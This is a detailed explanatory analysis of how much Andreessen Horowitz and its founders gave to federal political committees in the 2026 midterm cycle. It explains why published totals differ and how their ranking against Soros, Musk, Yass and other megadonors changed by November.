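### How partisan was the giving?

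Fairshake and Leading the Future, which support both parties, received $97.5 million, about 84% of the total. MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee received $12.9 million, about 11%. Even if all of the remaining $5.1 million had gone to Republicans, openly Republican groups would have received less than 16%.

The two networks put substantial money into both parties' contests. Through July 28, 2026, their Republican affiliates had spent $40.5 million on elections and their Democratic affiliates $39.7 million, according to Duong's figures. Leading the Future had also transferred $10 million to each of its affiliates. These figures exclude $13.2 million that the main Fairshake committee spent directly.

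An even split between affiliates can still benefit one party more than the other. When Protect Progress supports one Democrat over another in a safe Democratic district, it affects which Democrat wins but not how many seats the party holds. The same is true of Defend American Jobs in a safe Republican district. Spending in close general elections matters more for control of Congress. If Democratic candidates in those races are more likely to support regulation, two networks that oppose it could end up favoring Republicans.

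White considers Fairshake's nonpartisanship a "veneer" that helped the crypto industry deny favoring Republicans. The industry's other giving offers some support for this view. White found in early 2026 that 92% of the money crypto companies and their executives gave directly to candidates or partisan committees went to Republicans. But Fairshake supported Slotkin over a Republican who wanted its help, and it lost donors who wanted a more Republican strategy, which suggests that its willingness to support Democrats is real.

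The firm's own party-linked gifts went just as heavily to Republicans. The Democratic candidates and committees on the April 21 list received less than $1 million from all the firm's partners combined. MAGA Inc. and the RNC alone received $12.9 million, so Republicans got at least 92% of the party-linked money, even without counting the two congressional super PACs.

A16z and its founders still gave a larger share to nonpartisan groups than their industries did overall. October 2026 figures from White's *Tech Influence Watch*, formerly Follow the Crypto, cover $505.6 million in contributions from crypto and AI companies and people connected to them. Of that total, 57% went to recipients that were nonpartisan or had no clear party and 38% went to Republicans, which leaves about 5% for Democrats.

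The "Republican" label on the Times's August list therefore matches the founders' party preference, but not most of their giving. The label also depended on gifts made in 2026. Before then, the founders had given MAGA Inc. $6 million, and the label probably required $10 million. The other Republican committees that Follow the Crypto listed on April 5 had received about $1.3 million from the firm's partners, and gifts to individual Republicans were too small to close the gap. The second $6 million for MAGA Inc., in March 2026, took Andreessen and Horowitz past the threshold.

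## Why do other counts of the same money differ, and what do they all miss?

Several other counts from the spring and summer of 2026 put the giving at between $50 million and $75 million, below the Times tally of over $115.5 million. They were mostly based on the same FEC reports but differed in whose gifts they included, which recipients they covered and when they started.

The lowest figure, $50 million, comes from the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* built by Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI. Public Citizen credited the firm with $51.65 million in July. Duong found $74 million. Theodore Schleifer, one of the reporters behind the Times's final donor list, had put the total at about $75 million in mid-April.

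| Count | Total | Whose gifts | Which recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, May 2026 | Over $115.5 million | The firm and both founders | All committees that report to the FEC |
| Schleifer, April 2026 | About $75 million | Probably the firm and both founders | Probably the crypto and AI super PACs |
| Duong | $74 million | The firm and both founders | The main crypto and AI committees |
| Public Citizen | $51.65 million | For-profit companies | Super PACs and hybrid PACs |
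| Transformer | $50 million | People who work at the firm | AI-related political groups |

A hybrid PAC has one account for limited gifts to candidates and another for unlimited independent spending.

### Two labels for the same $50 million

Transformer and Public Citizen both report that Leading the Future received $50 million, but they attribute the money to different donors. Transformer lists $25 million from each founder and notes that individual donations come from employees, "not from the company itself." Public Citizen treats all of it as corporate money, which makes a16z the largest corporate donor in its table of crypto, technology and online betting companies.

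News outlets also differed on who gave the money. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Andreessen and Horowitz "each personally gave $12.5 million" in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributed the next $25 million to the firm and its co-founders together.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the sources of the super PAC's first $25 million in three related entries, all dated August 22, 2025.

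| Name on the entry | Amount | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25,000,000 | See attribution below |
| Benjamin Horowitz | $12,500,000 | Partnership attribution |
| Marc Andreessen | $12,500,000 | Partnership attribution |

The firm gave $25 million in a single gift, under the current name of the company formerly called AH Capital Management. The other two entries split that gift between the founders.

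The report's totals confirm this. Contributions for the period came to $50.1 million: $25 million from the firm, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from Perplexity. Mistakenly adding the founders' entries would give $75.1 million. The error would be easy to overlook because the committee had raised that same amount by the end of March 2026, after a16z's second gift.

The source of the second $25 million is less clear. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on Molly White's tracker, lists it as two gifts of $12.5 million on February 11, 2026, one under each founder's name. But the page lists the August money the same way, without the firm's entry, so the February money may also have come from the firm's account.

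### Does a gift belong to the firm or its partners?

A16z's management company is a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that can choose how it is taxed. That choice determines how the FEC treats its political gifts, according to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*.

The FEC treats an LLC as a corporation if it files its taxes as one or has publicly traded shares. It may then give to super PACs but not to candidates. If the LLC files as a partnership or makes no choice, the FEC treats it as a partnership, and it must tell the recipient in writing which partners are contributing and how much to attribute to each.

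In an FEC example, four partners receive 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of a firm's profits. If the firm gives a candidate $1,000 on behalf of all four, it can attribute $300, $200, $250 and $250 to them. The gift counts against the firm's contribution limit and each partner's. Contributions to super PACs have no limits, so their attribution matters only for disclosure.

Partners can also agree on a different split, or attribute a gift to only some of them. In that case, the firm must take the money from those partners' profits alone. If a16z followed this rule in August 2025, Andreessen and Horowitz each paid $12.5 million and the firm's other partners paid nothing.

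This supports describing the gift as the founders' money. It could also be called the firm's, because the payment came from the firm's account and the firm describes such gifts as its own, as a16z crypto did in 2024. But the FEC calls a partnership's gift "a type of joint contribution," so naming the partners as contributors is not wrong in itself.

Calling the contributions "corporate" is accurate if the word only means that a business made the payment. It is misleading in the FEC's terms, because the filing's "partnership attribution" notes indicate that the agency's partnership rules apply. Calling them "personal" is incomplete because it leaves out the firm that sent the money.

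Until 2022, it was unclear whether super PACs had to report the people behind an LLC's gift. The FEC's commissioners had split 3–3 in earlier cases, according to *Donors and Super PACs Beware* (2022), a client note from the law firm Nossaman. That year, the agency announced that it would enforce the attribution rules and that a super PAC must check whether an LLC's gift is attributable to individuals.

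### One Fairshake gift, three possible totals

The firm's gift of about $24 million to the Fairshake network shows how attribution changes a count. Citation Needed lists $11.9 million to Fairshake from each founder on December 10, 2025, or $23.8 million in total. Ithildin also lists $50,000 from Andreessen to each of Fairshake's two affiliates on the same day. If Horowitz gave the affiliates the same amounts, the total is exactly $24 million.

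| Recipient | Whole gift | Andreessen's share | Horowitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | $23,800,000 | $11,900,000 | $11,900,000 |
| Defend American Jobs | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 (inferred) |
| Protect Progress | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 (inferred) |
| Total | $24,000,000 | $12,000,000 | $12,000,000 |

A researcher who counts only companies would credit all $24 million to a16z, while one who counts only individuals would credit $12 million to each of the two founders. Adding the two counts together would give $48 million, twice the real amount.

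The choice of label also affects profiles of the two men. Ithildin reports $24.77 million in "personal political contributions" by Andreessen, almost all of it his shares of the gifts to Leading the Future and Fairshake. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, credits the founders with giving $67 million to Fairshake. That figure matches the firm's $44 million for the 2024 elections plus the $23 million it gave in November 2024.

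### How far the totals can be reconciled

Duong's $74 million is the easiest to explain. It covers money given since January 2025 to the main crypto and AI committees, which means $50 million for Leading the Future and $24 million for Fairshake. Reaching the Times tally takes four additions:

- About $23.5 million that a16z gave the Fairshake network in November 2024
- $12 million to MAGA Inc.
- Nearly $900,000 to the Republican National Committee
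- About $5.1 million to all other recipients

These bring the total to about $115.5 million.

Schleifer's figure of about $75 million probably covers the same gifts as Duong's. If so, most of the $40 million difference between his April figure and the Times's May total comes from including more recipients and starting the count earlier, not from the firm and its founders giving $40 million in a month. The March gifts to MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee, about $6.9 million together, may have been new information, since monthly filers had until April 20 to report them.

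#### Public Citizen's missing Fairshake gift

Public Citizen counted contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies, using FEC data through March 2026. Its total for Andreessen Horowitz is $51.65 million, with $50 million going to Leading the Future and $1.65 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund. The founders' gifts to MAGA Inc. are missing because the count covers only companies. The FEC's calendar would also exclude the November 2024 gift to Fairshake, which falls in the previous election cycle.

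The rule does not explain why the December 2025 gift to Fairshake is also missing. That money came from the same firm, and Public Citizen included similar gifts from Coinbase and Ripple. Public Citizen may have classified the a16z gift as individual money because databases list it under the founders' names. By its count, Fairshake raised $135 million, including $82 million from companies. The remaining $53 million could include a16z's $24 million.

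The omission affects Public Citizen's conclusion that a16z had "apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI. The firm did give less to crypto, roughly $25 million this cycle by White's estimate, compared with about $47 million in 2024. That is a reduction of about half, but Public Citizen's table shows no a16z money going to Fairshake.

#### White's wider circle of donors

Besides the founders, White's April 2026 list on Follow the Crypto includes chief operating officer Anthony Albanese, investor David Ulevitch and several general partners. It also includes gifts from Horowitz's wife, Felicia, such as $7,000 to Pete Aguilar's campaign.

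These people add little to the total, because most of their gifts went to candidates and other committees with low contribution limits, but they show how hard it is to find every gift. Filings from two committees supporting Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, list a general partner named "Mark Andreessen," so a search for the correct spelling, "Marc," would miss more than $9,000.

The April list comes to about $61 million without Fairshake, and adding White's $24 million for that network brings it to $85 million. The list had only $6 million for MAGA Inc., half of the Times figure, and did not yet include the trust's gift to the Republican National Committee. Adding the other $6 million for MAGA Inc., the trust's gift and the November 2024 gift brings the total within about $1 million of the Times tally. The match is partly luck, because the list contains other partners' gifts and may lack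 a $1.5 million gift that Public Citizen counted.

White's count also starts on a different date from the others. Her tracker includes $23 million that Coinbase gave Fairshake on December 20, 2024, according to Citation Needed. Her early-2026 figure of $24 million for a16z leaves out the firm's similar gift from November 2024. A cutoff between the two dates would explain this, although the tracker also lists a few gifts to candidates from September 2024. Including only Coinbase's gift makes its contribution to the midterms look larger relative to a16z's.

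The front page of the same tracker, now called *Tech Influence Watch*, lists $139.9 million for Andreessen Horowitz. White describes this as money to Trump and his family, in a section on possible favors in return, so it is not an update of the $115.5 million in midterm contributions.

### Gifts to nonprofits

None of these counts can include secret gifts to nonprofits. The nonprofit most closely linked to a16z's known giving is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group affiliated with Leading the Future. It runs issue campaigns and organizes supporters against stricter AI regulation, according to Citation Needed.

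One publicly known donor to the nonprofit Build American AI is the super PAC Leading the Future, which reported giving it $500,000 on October 9, 2025. The super PAC had to disclose its own donors, so the Times tally already includes any a16z money in that payment. The tally would not include a gift that the firm or its founders made directly to the nonprofit. There is no public evidence of such a gift, but the law would not require anyone to disclose it.

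The undisclosed amounts could be large. In April 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future said that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. The three super PACs in this network had disclosed only about $76 million in contributions through March. The remaining $64 million or so could include gifts to Build American AI, unpaid pledges, contributions to state committees and gifts received in early April. Public records do not show how much of it, if any, came from a16z.

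Citation Needed's tracker gives a slightly higher disclosed total for the three super PACs, $80.8 million, but it seems to count $5 million twice. Leading the Future sent that amount to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, in December 2025, and the tracker includes it in both committees' fundraising totals.

The crypto industry has similar nonprofits. One is Cedar Innovation Foundation, founded in early 2023. Josh Vlasto is a spokesman for both the foundation and Fairshake, and White suspects that the two groups also share donors. CNBC has identified Coinbase as one of the foundation's backers, but White does not identify a16z as one. Because of such nonprofits, she treats her total for the industry as a minimum.

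Soros, Musk and Yass can also give to nonprofits without disclosing it publicly. Counting all of those gifts could raise all four totals and might change their order.

### State elections, lobbying and related companies

A count that leaves out state committees could miss some of a16z's money, because Leading the Future also works in state politics. The missing sums can be large. Public Citizen reported that Meta was putting $65 million into state-level super PACs, more than a16z and its founders gave Leading the Future in the Times tally. Including state gifts would add most to the totals of donors who focus on governors, legislatures or ballot measures, so a16z's total could rise but still shrink relative to a rival's.

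Lobbying is a separate expense. The firm spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Ithildin, an anonymous website whose figure warrants some caution. That is about 3% of the Times tally and covers only one year. The site names McDermott Will & Emery, Cornerstone Government Affairs and BGR Group as outside lobbying firms.

Lobbyists try to influence people who already hold office, so their fees do not belong in a count of election contributions. Those fees would belong in a broader measure of political spending, which should also include what Musk's companies and other donors' businesses spend on lobbying.

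Counting gifts from companies a16z has invested in would change the total much more. Duong identified Ripple, Coinbase and Uniswap as a16z-backed companies and found that they had given Fairshake over $81 million since January 2025. Adding that would bring the Times tally to about $197 million.

But investing in these companies does not make their gifts a16z's own, because their managers decide what to give and other investors share the cost. If every investor got credit for the same gift, one Coinbase payment could appear in several donors' totals. Counting gifts from companies that a donor controls is easier to justify. Applying that rule to everyone could raise Musk's total if his companies made gifts that the ranking left out.

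### Money promised but not paid

Federal totals also leave out unpaid pledges, though donors soon pay some of them. In November 2024, Fairshake announced $48 million in commitments for the next election cycle, according to Bloomberg. That amount matches the combined pledges from Coinbase and a16z, and a16z paid its pledge within days.

Other promises have been less reliable guides to how much money a committee receives. Fellowship PAC, a newer crypto committee, claimed in September 2025 to have $100 million in commitments. White found that the committee's January 2026 filing showed no receipts and no cash. By the end of March, the committee had received $11 million, according to Public Citizen.

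The $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch also exceeded its early receipts, but neither the announcement nor the filings show whether a16z had promised more than it gave. The Times ranking leaves out other donors' pledges too, so counting pledges only for a16z would make the comparison less fair.

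## How did the total compare with Soros, Musk and Yass?

As of mid-May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had contributed $12.6 million more than the investor George Soros, who ranked second in the Times tally. Elon Musk and Jeff Yass were much further behind. The Latin Times listed all four totals.

| Donor | Disclosed federal contributions | Lead of a16z and its founders |
|---|---|---|
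| a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz | $115.5 million | |
| George Soros | $102.9 million | $12.6 million (12%) |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $30.5 million (36%) |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $33.7 million (41%) |

None of these totals was a record. Soros gave $128 million in the whole 2022 midterm cycle, according to *Billionaire George Soros has donated $102 million ahead of the midterms* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Musk spent at least $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending*.

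### Soros: two payments to his own super PAC

Soros survived the Holocaust in Hungary, made his fortune on Wall Street and has funded Democrats for more than two decades. About 99% of his 2026 total went to Democracy PAC, a super PAC he founded in 2019.

The money came in two payments. Geosor Corp, an investment company that Soros owns, gave $52 million in 2025. The Fund for Policy Reform, a nonprofit in his Open Society Foundations, gave another $50 million on January 13, 2026. That date comes from *He's Doing It Again!* (Vazquez, 2026), an article hostile to Soros that cites the FEC filing. Soros had given only $793,800 in his own name by late June, according to the New York Post article *George Soros has funneled staggering $103M into midterms so far* (Fahmy, Calder and Spector, 2026).

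Democracy PAC mostly passes its money to other groups. In the first three months of 2026, it gave $9 million to the main super PAC for Senate Democrats. Democracy PAC's July 2026 report to the FEC shows $30.7 million in contributions to other political committees since January. Its contributions between April and June included $3.5 million to the Working Families Party's PAC and $2 million to HMP, the main super PAC for House Democrats.

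Much of the money that put Soros second had not yet left his network. The Times counted what his organizations gave to Democracy PAC, a super PAC that still had $72.9 million in the bank at the start of April.

Soros handed control of his political operation to his son Alex in 2023, as Osmonbekov noted. The super PAC's treasurer, who signed the July report, is Michael Vachon, whom The Chronicle of Philanthropy identified as Soros's spokesman during the 2022 midterms.

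### Musk: his own super PAC and Republican committees

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending. Less than six weeks later, he gave $15 million to three Republican super PACs. He was feuding with President Trump over a spending bill at the time, and within days he announced plans for a new political party, according to *Elon Musk gave $15 million to Republican allies* (Schouten, 2025).

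Musk's known gifts account for nearly all of the $85 million. NBC News' *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions* reported the December contributions and the later 2025 money for America PAC, and Gizmodo reported the 2026 gifts.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | America PAC, Musk's own super PAC | Over $45 million |
| June 27, 2025 | MAGA Inc. | $5 million |
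| June 27, 2025 | Senate and Congressional Leadership Funds | $5 million each |
| December 2025 | Senate and Congressional Leadership Funds | $5 million each |
| Late 2025 | America PAC | $2.9 million |
| January 2026 | Fight for Kentucky, which supports Senate candidate Nate Morris | $10 million |
| March 2026 | America PAC | About $1.6 million |
| Total | | About $84.5 million |

America PAC received about $49.5 million, or 58% of Musk's total. He gave most of that in the first half of 2025, when he was trying unsuccessfully to elect a conservative judge to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Over half of the money counted as Musk's midterm contributions therefore dates from those six months, and some of it paid for that state court race.

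### Yass: school choice, Trump and an Ohio governor's race

Yass cofounded Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm that invested early in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He is a leading supporter of school choice, including public funding for private education. The Keystone's *This pro-voucher Pa. billionaire is looking to influence midterm elections*, published in May, named five main recipients of his federal giving and put the total at over $82 million, close to the Times figure.

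| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| V PAC | Supports Vivek Ramaswamy for governor of Ohio | $20 million |
| MAGA Inc. | Supports Trump | $16 million |
| School Freedom Fund | Supports candidates who favor school vouchers | $15 million |
| AFC Victory Fund | Promotes school choice | $4 million |
| Aurora Action Network | Supports a ballot measure in Alaska | $675,000 |

These gifts total $55.7 million, about two thirds of his giving, which leaves about $26 million unaccounted for. The Revolving Door Project lists two smaller gifts from 2025: $740,100 to a fund for Senate Republicans and $100,000 to one run by House whip Tom Emmer.

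Yass gave the $16 million to MAGA Inc. in the first half of 2025, while Trump was repeatedly postponing the deadline Congress had set for ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. Susquehanna kept part of its stake in the final deal. Like a16z's founders, Yass had business interests that depended on federal decisions, but a larger share of his known contributions went to openly Republican causes.

### State politics and relatives' gifts

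The Times left out purely state committees, but federally registered committees can also spend on state elections, so the four totals still include some money for state politics. Yass's gifts to support Ramaswamy and the Alaska measure come to $20.7 million, a quarter of his total. Without them, his total would be about $61 million. Musk's total includes the America PAC money for Wisconsin, though the size of his gifts does not show how much the super PAC spent there.

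The Times total for Soros probably leaves out a large state contribution. In September 2025, his family gave $10 million to the campaign for a California ballot measure to redraw the state's congressional districts, according to Political Wire (2025), which quoted the Times. Democracy PAC and gifts in Soros's own name account for all but about $100,000 of his $102.9 million, so that total cannot include the California gift.

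By the same calculation, gifts from Alex Soros hardly affect the comparison. The Times combined father and son on its August list and may have done so in May, but Alex's personal giving could have added only about $100,000 to the May total. Other relatives gave more. Fahmy (2026) reported in *Nearly a dozen members of wealthy Soros clan pouring money* that nearly a dozen family members had given over $1.6 million to congressional candidates by early July.

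Adding the California gift would raise Soros's total to $112.9 million. Including the relatives' contributions as well would bring it to about $114.5 million, still in second place and $1 million below a16z and its founders. This comparison excludes any state contributions that a16z or its founders may have made.

Musk and Yass had individual entries on the August list that RecentlyHeard reposted, so their May totals probably contain no gifts from relatives.

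### When does the order change?

Several reasonable changes to the counting rules would put someone else first.

| Rule | a16z and its founders | Soros | Musk | Yass | Largest donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times's rules | $115.5 million | $102.9 million | $85 million | $81.8 million | a16z and its founders |
| Only gifts since January 1, 2025 | About $92 million | At least $102 million | About $85 million | At most $81.8 million | Soros |
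| Andreessen and Horowitz listed separately | About $58 million each | $102.9 million | $85 million | $81.8 million | Soros |
| The firm without its founders' own gifts | $97.5 million to $102.6 million | $102.9 million | $85 million | $81.8 million | Soros, narrowly |
| No gifts to Fairshake | $68 million | $102.9 million | $85 million | $81.8 million | Soros |
| Only money under a person's own name | About $58 million each at most | Under $1 million | About $85 million | At most $81.8 million | Musk |

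#### The starting date

Starting the count on January 1, 2025, as the FEC does, would remove a16z's November 2024 gift to the Fairshake network and leave about $92 million.

Soros's total would barely change, because Geosor gave its $52 million in 2025 and the Fund for Policy Reform gave its $50 million in 2026. At least $102 million remains under either date, so he would lead a16z by about $10 million. Musk's listed gifts also date from 2025 or later, so his total would stay close to $85 million and a16z would be second. The firm therefore ranks first only if the November gift counts toward the 2026 midterms.

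The Times had published a much lower total a month earlier. Its April 16 article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Talarico Leads a Democratic Cash Surge*, said that a16z had made "about $77 million in disclosed federal contributions this cycle." That would have ranked fourth, behind the May totals for Soros, Musk and Yass. The same article already credited Soros's groups with $102 million. As with Schleifer's similar April figure, most of the increase in a16z's total by May probably came from counting more gifts rather than from new giving.

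#### Separate entries for the founders

Split evenly, the $115.5 million comes to $57.75 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz, well below Yass's total. One founder would need credit for about 89% of the money to pass Soros's total, and FEC records divide the group's largest gifts equally between them.

The result is much closer if the founders' personal gifts are left out. The Times credited the firm with $97.5 million for Fairshake and Leading the Future. Smaller gifts from the firm and its founders, excluding those to MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee, come to about $5.1 million. The founders made some of these gifts personally, so the firm's own total was less than the combined $102.6 million, which is itself just below Soros's total.

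By the Times's own attributions, the firm outspent Soros only if its founders' personal gifts are included. This affects Morrow and Mascorro's claim that a company had become a bigger political spender than Soros.

#### Leaving out Fairshake

Without the $47.5 million for Fairshake, a16z and its founders would have given $68 million, $13.8 million less than Yass. This shows how much their position depends on crypto, but excluding Fairshake is not a fair way to rank donors because it removes a huge recipient from one donor's total and leaves the other three unchanged.

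Andreessen Horowitz and its founders still rank first when each donor's largest known recipient is excluded, but their lead could be as small as about $3.7 million. They gave $65.5 million excluding Leading the Future. Yass gave at most $61.8 million excluding V PAC, Musk about $35.5 million excluding America PAC, and Soros less than $1 million excluding Democracy PAC.

#### Gifts that were not yet public

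Reporting delays could also have hidden a change in the order, because the records available in mid-May mostly stopped at March 31. A gift of about $13 million in April could have put Soros in the lead, but the July report from Democracy PAC, his main super PAC, shows no contributions from April through June.

### Can one fairly compare a firm with individuals?

A16z and its founders can reasonably be counted as a single political donor. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that the firm would, "for the first time, get involved with politics." He described a shared aim of advancing technology, not his personal party preference. He and Andreessen have also given matching amounts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. They own stakes in the same business and stand to profit from the same crypto and AI investments.

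Soros's total depends even more on grouping. Treating every payer as a separate donor would divide it into $52 million from Geosor, $50 million from the Fund for Policy Reform and less than $1 million from Soros himself. None of the three would come close to Musk or Yass. Attributing the $50 million to Soros is especially generous, because the money legally belonged to a nonprofit. Splitting a16z's total but not Soros's would be inconsistent.

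By that strict standard, a16z might still come first. If the firm itself paid all of the $97.5 million that the Times credits to it, it gave more than any other single payer among the four donors. But the source of the second $25 million for Leading the Future is uncertain. If the founders paid it from their own accounts, the firm's total would fall to $72.5 million and Musk would come first.

The objection to grouping is stronger for Musk and Yass, whose totals each represent one person. Musk gave about 47% more than either a16z founder's half share, and Yass about 42% more, but most readers who see the four names together will assume that each figure shows what one billionaire gave.

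Andreessen and Horowitz do not act together in everything, either. Horowitz gave to some Democrats who received nothing from Andreessen in the public lists.

The grouping rule also requires judgment about which business partners to count together. Yass has business partners at Susquehanna, but the Times listed him alone in August. A broader reading of "close business relationships" could add their gifts to his. Closing the gap would take almost $34 million, so this choice probably matters less than the starting date.

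Grouping contributions is better for identifying which political operation put the most money into the midterms, but it is a poor guide to how much any one person gave.

### "Largest known donor" and "largest individual donor"

a16z and its founders were the largest known donor so far under the Times's rules on disclosure, grouping and dates. Their lead over Soros is small enough that one secret gift from him could erase it. Fahmy and colleagues noted that Soros's network includes the Open Society Action Fund, a nonprofit whose tax filings for 2025 were not yet available in June.

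Neither Andreessen nor Horowitz was the largest individual donor. The New York Post named Soros as the largest, while Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, named Musk. Lake relied on a count by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, which put Musk's contributions at almost $71 million and Yass's at more than $55 million.

The advocacy group's figures used FEC data through March 1, which probably explains why Soros was not first. Democracy PAC reported quarterly and did not have to disclose the $50 million January gift until April 15. Without that gift, Soros's total was about $52 million, slightly less than Yass's. The group's count could not have included Soros's full $102 million, because its total for all billionaires' giving to recipients other than Republicans and conservative groups was only about $89 million.

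With the April filings included, Soros was the largest individual donor if gifts from his company and nonprofit count as his, while Musk was the largest if only gifts in a person's own name count.

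## Did the firm and its founders remain the largest donor?

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders still led the Times's donor list in late August 2026, but they finished the campaign in fourth place. Elon Musk, the industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, and One Nation, a nonprofit that supports Senate Republicans, had all passed them by mid-October.

| Donor | May (Times) | Late August (Times) | October 21 (AFP) | Early November (Times) |
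|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $90.5 million | Over $365 million | $445.6 million |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | Not in the top four | $70 million | Over $135 million | $150 million |
| One Nation | Not in the top four | $75.7 million | Almost $138 million | $137.9 million |
| a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz | $115.5 million | $115.3 million | Over $113 million | $116.4 million |
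| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $93.8 million | $109 million | $110.4 million |
| George Soros (with Alex from August) | $102.9 million | $103.7 million | At least $102 million | $103.4 million |
| Rank of a16z and its founders | First | First | Fourth | Fourth |

The May totals come from the Latin Times, the August totals from RecentlyHeard's repost, and AFP's totals from Hürriyet Daily News. The November totals come from a Newsweek article, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). They match the Spanish summary of the final Times list by Zdun and Schleifer where the two overlap. The Brazilian site InfoMoney carried that list in Portuguese on November 3, Election Day, as *“Midterms”: quem são os megadoadores do ciclo eleitoral mais caro da história?* (Zdun and Schleifer, 2026).

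### How late giving changed the order

In the August list, Musk was $24.8 million behind a16z and its founders. Quarterly filers had by then disclosed gifts only through June 30, and there were already signs that Musk would give more. According to *Elon Musk Is Firing Up the Vote-Buying Machine Again* (Novak, 2026), the Times reported on July 30 that he had authorized his super PAC, America PAC, to spend up to $120 million helping Republicans. This authorization did not affect the ranking because it was not a contribution.

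Musk had passed a16z and its founders by September at the latest. He gave at least $276 million in the third quarter, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026). AFP reported that this included $158 million in September to the Republican Senate Leadership Fund. He may have passed them before the Times published its August list, because some of the other roughly $120 million could date from July or August. The quarterly reports that showed who had given more were not due until October 15.

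Most of Musk's new money went to three committees he had already supported. He had given America PAC about $49.5 million by the spring and $216 million by mid-October. His contributions to the Senate Leadership Fund rose from $10 million to $168 million, and those to its House counterpart, the Congressional Leadership Fund, rose from $10 million to $30 million. The Senate fund passed $158 million to Texas PAC, the largest backer of Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the state's Senate race.

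The Uihleins more than doubled their total after August. Political Wire noted that Richard Uihlein gave $66 million to one super PAC in the third quarter. One Nation, the nonprofit arm of the Senate Leadership Fund, increased its total by about $62 million, and AFP reported that its money went to the fund.

Contributions from the 20 largest donors totaled $1.2 billion on the August list and about $1.95 billion on the final one. Musk accounts for nearly half of the increase. Some Democrats also gave late. AFP put contributions from Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, at $52.6 million as of October 21, and the final Times list put them at $84.8 million.

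Donors who give early rank higher in spring and summer tallies. Andreessen and Horowitz had given almost all their money by the end of March, more than seven months before the vote. Musk gave about three quarters of his after July 1.

### Why did the total for a16z and its founders barely move?

The Times's total for the firm and its founders fell by at least $200,000 between May and August, then rose by $1.1 million by the final list, for a net increase of less than 1%. AFP's October breakdown listed the same amounts the Times had reported in May, $50 million for Leading the Future and $12 million for MAGA Inc., so the firm and its founders had made no large new gifts to either group.

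The cause of the drop between May and August is unknown. Coverage of the two lists mentions no refund and no change in the rules. The total could have fallen because a committee returned part of a gift, or because the Times corrected a joint fundraising gift it had counted twice. The total for George and Alex Soros also fell by $300,000 between the August and November lists, so a correction of this size would not be unusual.

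AFP's October figure is lower probably because AFP left out smaller gifts to Fairshake's two affiliates. It reported $46.8 million going to Fairshake, compared with the $47.5 million that Engadget and others reported from the Times in May. The firm's two big gifts to the main Fairshake committee, about $23 million and $23.8 million, add up to AFP's $46.8 million.

That accounts for $700,000 of the gap of up to $2.3 million between AFP's total and the August list. AFP may also have missed the Andreessen-linked trust's gift of nearly $900,000 to the Republican National Committee. The total therefore probably appeared to fall to $113 million because the two counts differed, not because anyone returned money.

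### Musk's total depends on what counts as his

By early November, published totals for Musk ranged from $365 million to $474 million.

| Count | Musk's total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AFP | Over $365 million | FEC records available on October 21 |
| Popular Information | $436 million | FEC records through the pre-election reports |
| The Times's donor list | $445.6 million | FEC records through October 14, including a nonprofit he controls |
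| The Times's count of Musk's giving | $474 million | Federal and state political groups since January 1, 2025 |
| Bloomberg, in December | $486 million | Adds the final days before the election |

Mesa reported that the $445.6 million includes money from the nonprofit, United States of America Inc., while AFP did not say whether it had counted the group. The two totals are about $80 million apart. AFP made its count the day before the pre-election reports were due, so it would have missed most gifts from the first two weeks of October. The published totals do not show how much of the gap came from the nonprofit and how much from those gifts.

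Musk's total would be much lower still without the money he gave through other entities. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that FEC records show slightly over $110 million in individual contributions from him as of mid-October. The other $335 million or so came through entities such as the Elon Musk Revocable Trust and United States of America Inc.

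Including the trust is easy to justify because it holds Musk's own money. The case for including the nonprofit is less clear, since other people could have contributed to it without the public knowing. But the Times credited George Soros with $50 million from a nonprofit in his network, so it would be consistent to credit Musk with the money from his. The choice does not affect who came first, because AFP's figure alone was more than three times the total for a16z and its founders.

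Even under the strictest counting rule, the firm and its founders would no longer be the largest donor. If only gifts in Musk's own name counted, his $110 million would be less than their $116.4 million, but the Uihleins would still be ahead with $150 million.

Theodore Schleifer of the Times calculated Musk's $474 million total from Internal Revenue Service and state records as well as the FEC's, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’: Musk’s midterm donations hit a record $474M*. About $16 million of the total went to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. The count starts on January 1, 2025, eight weeks later than the donor list. By this count, Musk is the largest donor ever in a single cycle, apart from candidates who paid for their own campaigns. No one has published an equally broad count for a16z and its founders, so the $474 million is not comparable to their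 $116.4 million.

Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, an analysis for the newsletter Popular Information, put Musk at $436 million, nearly $10 million less than the figure in the Times's donor list. The difference is about the size of the gift Musk's trust made to Lone Star Liberty PAC, a group supporting Paxton, but he made other gifts of that size, so the match may be a coincidence.

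### Listed separately, the founders tied for sixth

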